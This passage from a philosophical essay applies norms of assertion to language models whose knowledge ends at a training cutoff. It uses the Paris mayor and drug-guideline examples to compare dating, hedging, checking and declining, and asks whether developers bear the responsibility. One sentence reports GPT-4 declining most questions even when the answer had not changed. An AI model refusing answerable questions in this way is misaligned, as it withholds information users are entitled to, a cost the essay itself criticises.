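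The norms give different verdicts if the corpus contains nothing about the election. Assuming a constant rate of departure from office, a model asked in April would assign a probability of 0.96 to the January report still being true. The probability view then allows the sentence, and Lackey's norm may allow it too. Williamson's doesn't, because Hidalgo had left office on 28 March. A user would probably call this an understandable mistake. On Williamson's view that description is right, since an assertion can break the norm for reasons the speaker couldn't have discovered.

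The drug differs from the other two examples because a recommendation can be overturned without any change in the drug. An old report about who is mayor stops being true when the mayor leaves office, but if a new trial shows that a treatment does more harm than good, the old claim that it was beneficial was never true. Adding a date to such a claim doesn't make it true. "As of 2023, drug A was the safest treatment" is false if the drug was always dangerous. "In 2023, the guidelines recommended drug A" is still true, because it reports what people advised. So the date has to apply to the advice or the evidence, not the drug's effect.

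A speaker may also need more than knowledge to assert a medical claim. Lackey describes a specialist who gives a patient a diagnosis entirely on a colleague's word. Lackey thinks the specialist knows the diagnosis but still shouldn't flatly assert it, because the patient is relying on the specialist's own expertise. Others deny that she knows it, or think that anything wrong with her conduct is unrelated to norms of assertion. If Lackey is right, a language model should name a guideline it learned in training and give its year, rather than present it as its own expert opinion, even while the guideline is current.

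### Dating, hedging, checking and declining

If the model can't search, a good answer to the question about Paris would be "As of January 2026 the mayor was Anne Hidalgo, and an election was due in March." The date makes the claim true, and the election tells the user why it may be out of date. A date alone would help less, since someone who doesn't follow French politics may not know how much can change in eleven months. The date also has to be right, which is difficult for a model that misjudges where its knowledge of a subject ends.

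Adding a date can itself mislead when nothing is likely to have changed. "As of January 2026, Paris was the capital of France" is true, but people generally assume that a speaker mentions a date because it matters, so a reader could reasonably wonder whether the capital has since changed.

Hedging avoids the lottery problem, since it's acceptable to say that a lottery ticket is probably a loser, but not that it is a loser. But a hedged claim also needs justification. After an election that Hidalgo had a 60 percent chance of winning, "Hidalgo is probably still the mayor" would be weakly supported. If the corpus showed that she wasn't standing, the claim would be unjustified. The user also can't tell from "probably" whether the doubt comes from old information, conflicting sources or something else.

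Hedging every answer is a poor policy because it puts the same warning on answers that need it and answers that don't. Suppose 50 of a system's 1,000 answers are out of date. Checking an answer takes the user one unit of effort, and relying on an outdated one wastes ten.

| Warning and response | Answers checked | Outdated answers relied on | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On every answer, and the user checks them all | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
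| On every answer, and the user ignores it | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| On 100 answers that include 45 of the outdated ones, and the user checks those | 100 | 5 | 150 |

With these invented costs, a user who sees the same warning on every answer is right to ignore it, and so gains nothing from it. Checking every answer is worthwhile only if an outdated answer costs more than 20 times as much as a check. A selective warning is much more useful, but the system must be able to identify, at least roughly, which facts change.

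Of the four remedies, only checking can justify a present-tense answer when the old report no longer does. Under the earlier rule for selective checking, a system should check the drug recommendation even if it probably hasn't changed, because an error would be harmful, but it can skip checking the capital.

A system that declines to answer can't break any norm of assertion, but it withholds a claim about an earlier date that it was entitled to make and that could have helped the user find the current answer. Someone who learns that Hidalgo was mayor before a March election, for example, can quickly look up the result. Declining makes more sense when the last known answer is nearly worthless, as with a question about yesterday's share price, and much less when the answer probably hasn't changed. In Zhang and Choi's test, GPT-4 declined most questions even when the answer hadn't changed.

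### If models assert nothing

It may seem a mistake to apply any of these norms to a language model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes an assertion as a speaker putting forward a proposition that she represents as true. Goldberg quotes Richard Moran's stronger description of testimony as a speaker's "guarantee" of the truth of her words. A model has no obvious way to give a guarantee. Nobody can punish it for a mistake or make it apologise sincerely, and it may have no beliefs at all.

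Lack of belief doesn't settle the matter on its own, since Lackey's schoolteacher asserts something she doesn't believe. But the teacher has other beliefs, understands what she is doing, and answers to parents and colleagues for what she tells the class. The objection about guarantees is harder to answer, and we can grant it for this question.

If models assert nothing, the age of their information can't take away their right to assert it. But it can still keep a user's belief from being justified or from being knowledge. Bertrand Russell described someone who looks at a stopped clock and happens to read the correct time. The clock asserts nothing, but the person's true belief still isn't knowledge. If the person knows that the clock has stopped, the belief isn't justified either. A user who takes the mayor's name from a model is in a similar position. If she doesn't know that its information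 ended in January, she may be blameless for believing it. Once she knows the cutoff and remembers the election, the output gives her little reason to believe that Hidalgo is in office now.

Perhaps the developer is the one making the assertion. A bus company that leaves last year's timetable at a stop has misinformed its passengers, even if no employee has looked at that timetable for months. A developer can't know every sentence that its model will produce, so Williamson's norm is hard to apply sentence by sentence, but it can know a good deal about kinds of sentence. In the example of the 1,000 mayors, the developer doesn't know which 140 names will be wrong by December, but it can predict roughly how many will be. It is then responsible for a policy on which claims its product may make in the present tense without a date, and for how long after the corpus closes.

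Goldberg's conditions for what someone should have known also fit a developer better than a model. The developer's employees still hear the news after the training data ends, and customers may legitimately expect them to notice when a widely used product gives the wrong name for the mayor of Paris. Expecting them to notice every new museum director would be less reasonable. If the developer clearly publishes the cutoff, customers can reasonably expect even less, at least if they have seen it.

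A user who passes on a model's answer asserts it herself. If a journalist copies "Anne Hidalgo is the mayor of Paris" into an article in December 2026, her readers can hold her to that claim. To judge whether she may make it, she needs to know how old the information is. If the answer included "as of January 2026", she could repeat the dated claim or look up who won the election, which she may not realise she needs to do if the answer is undated.
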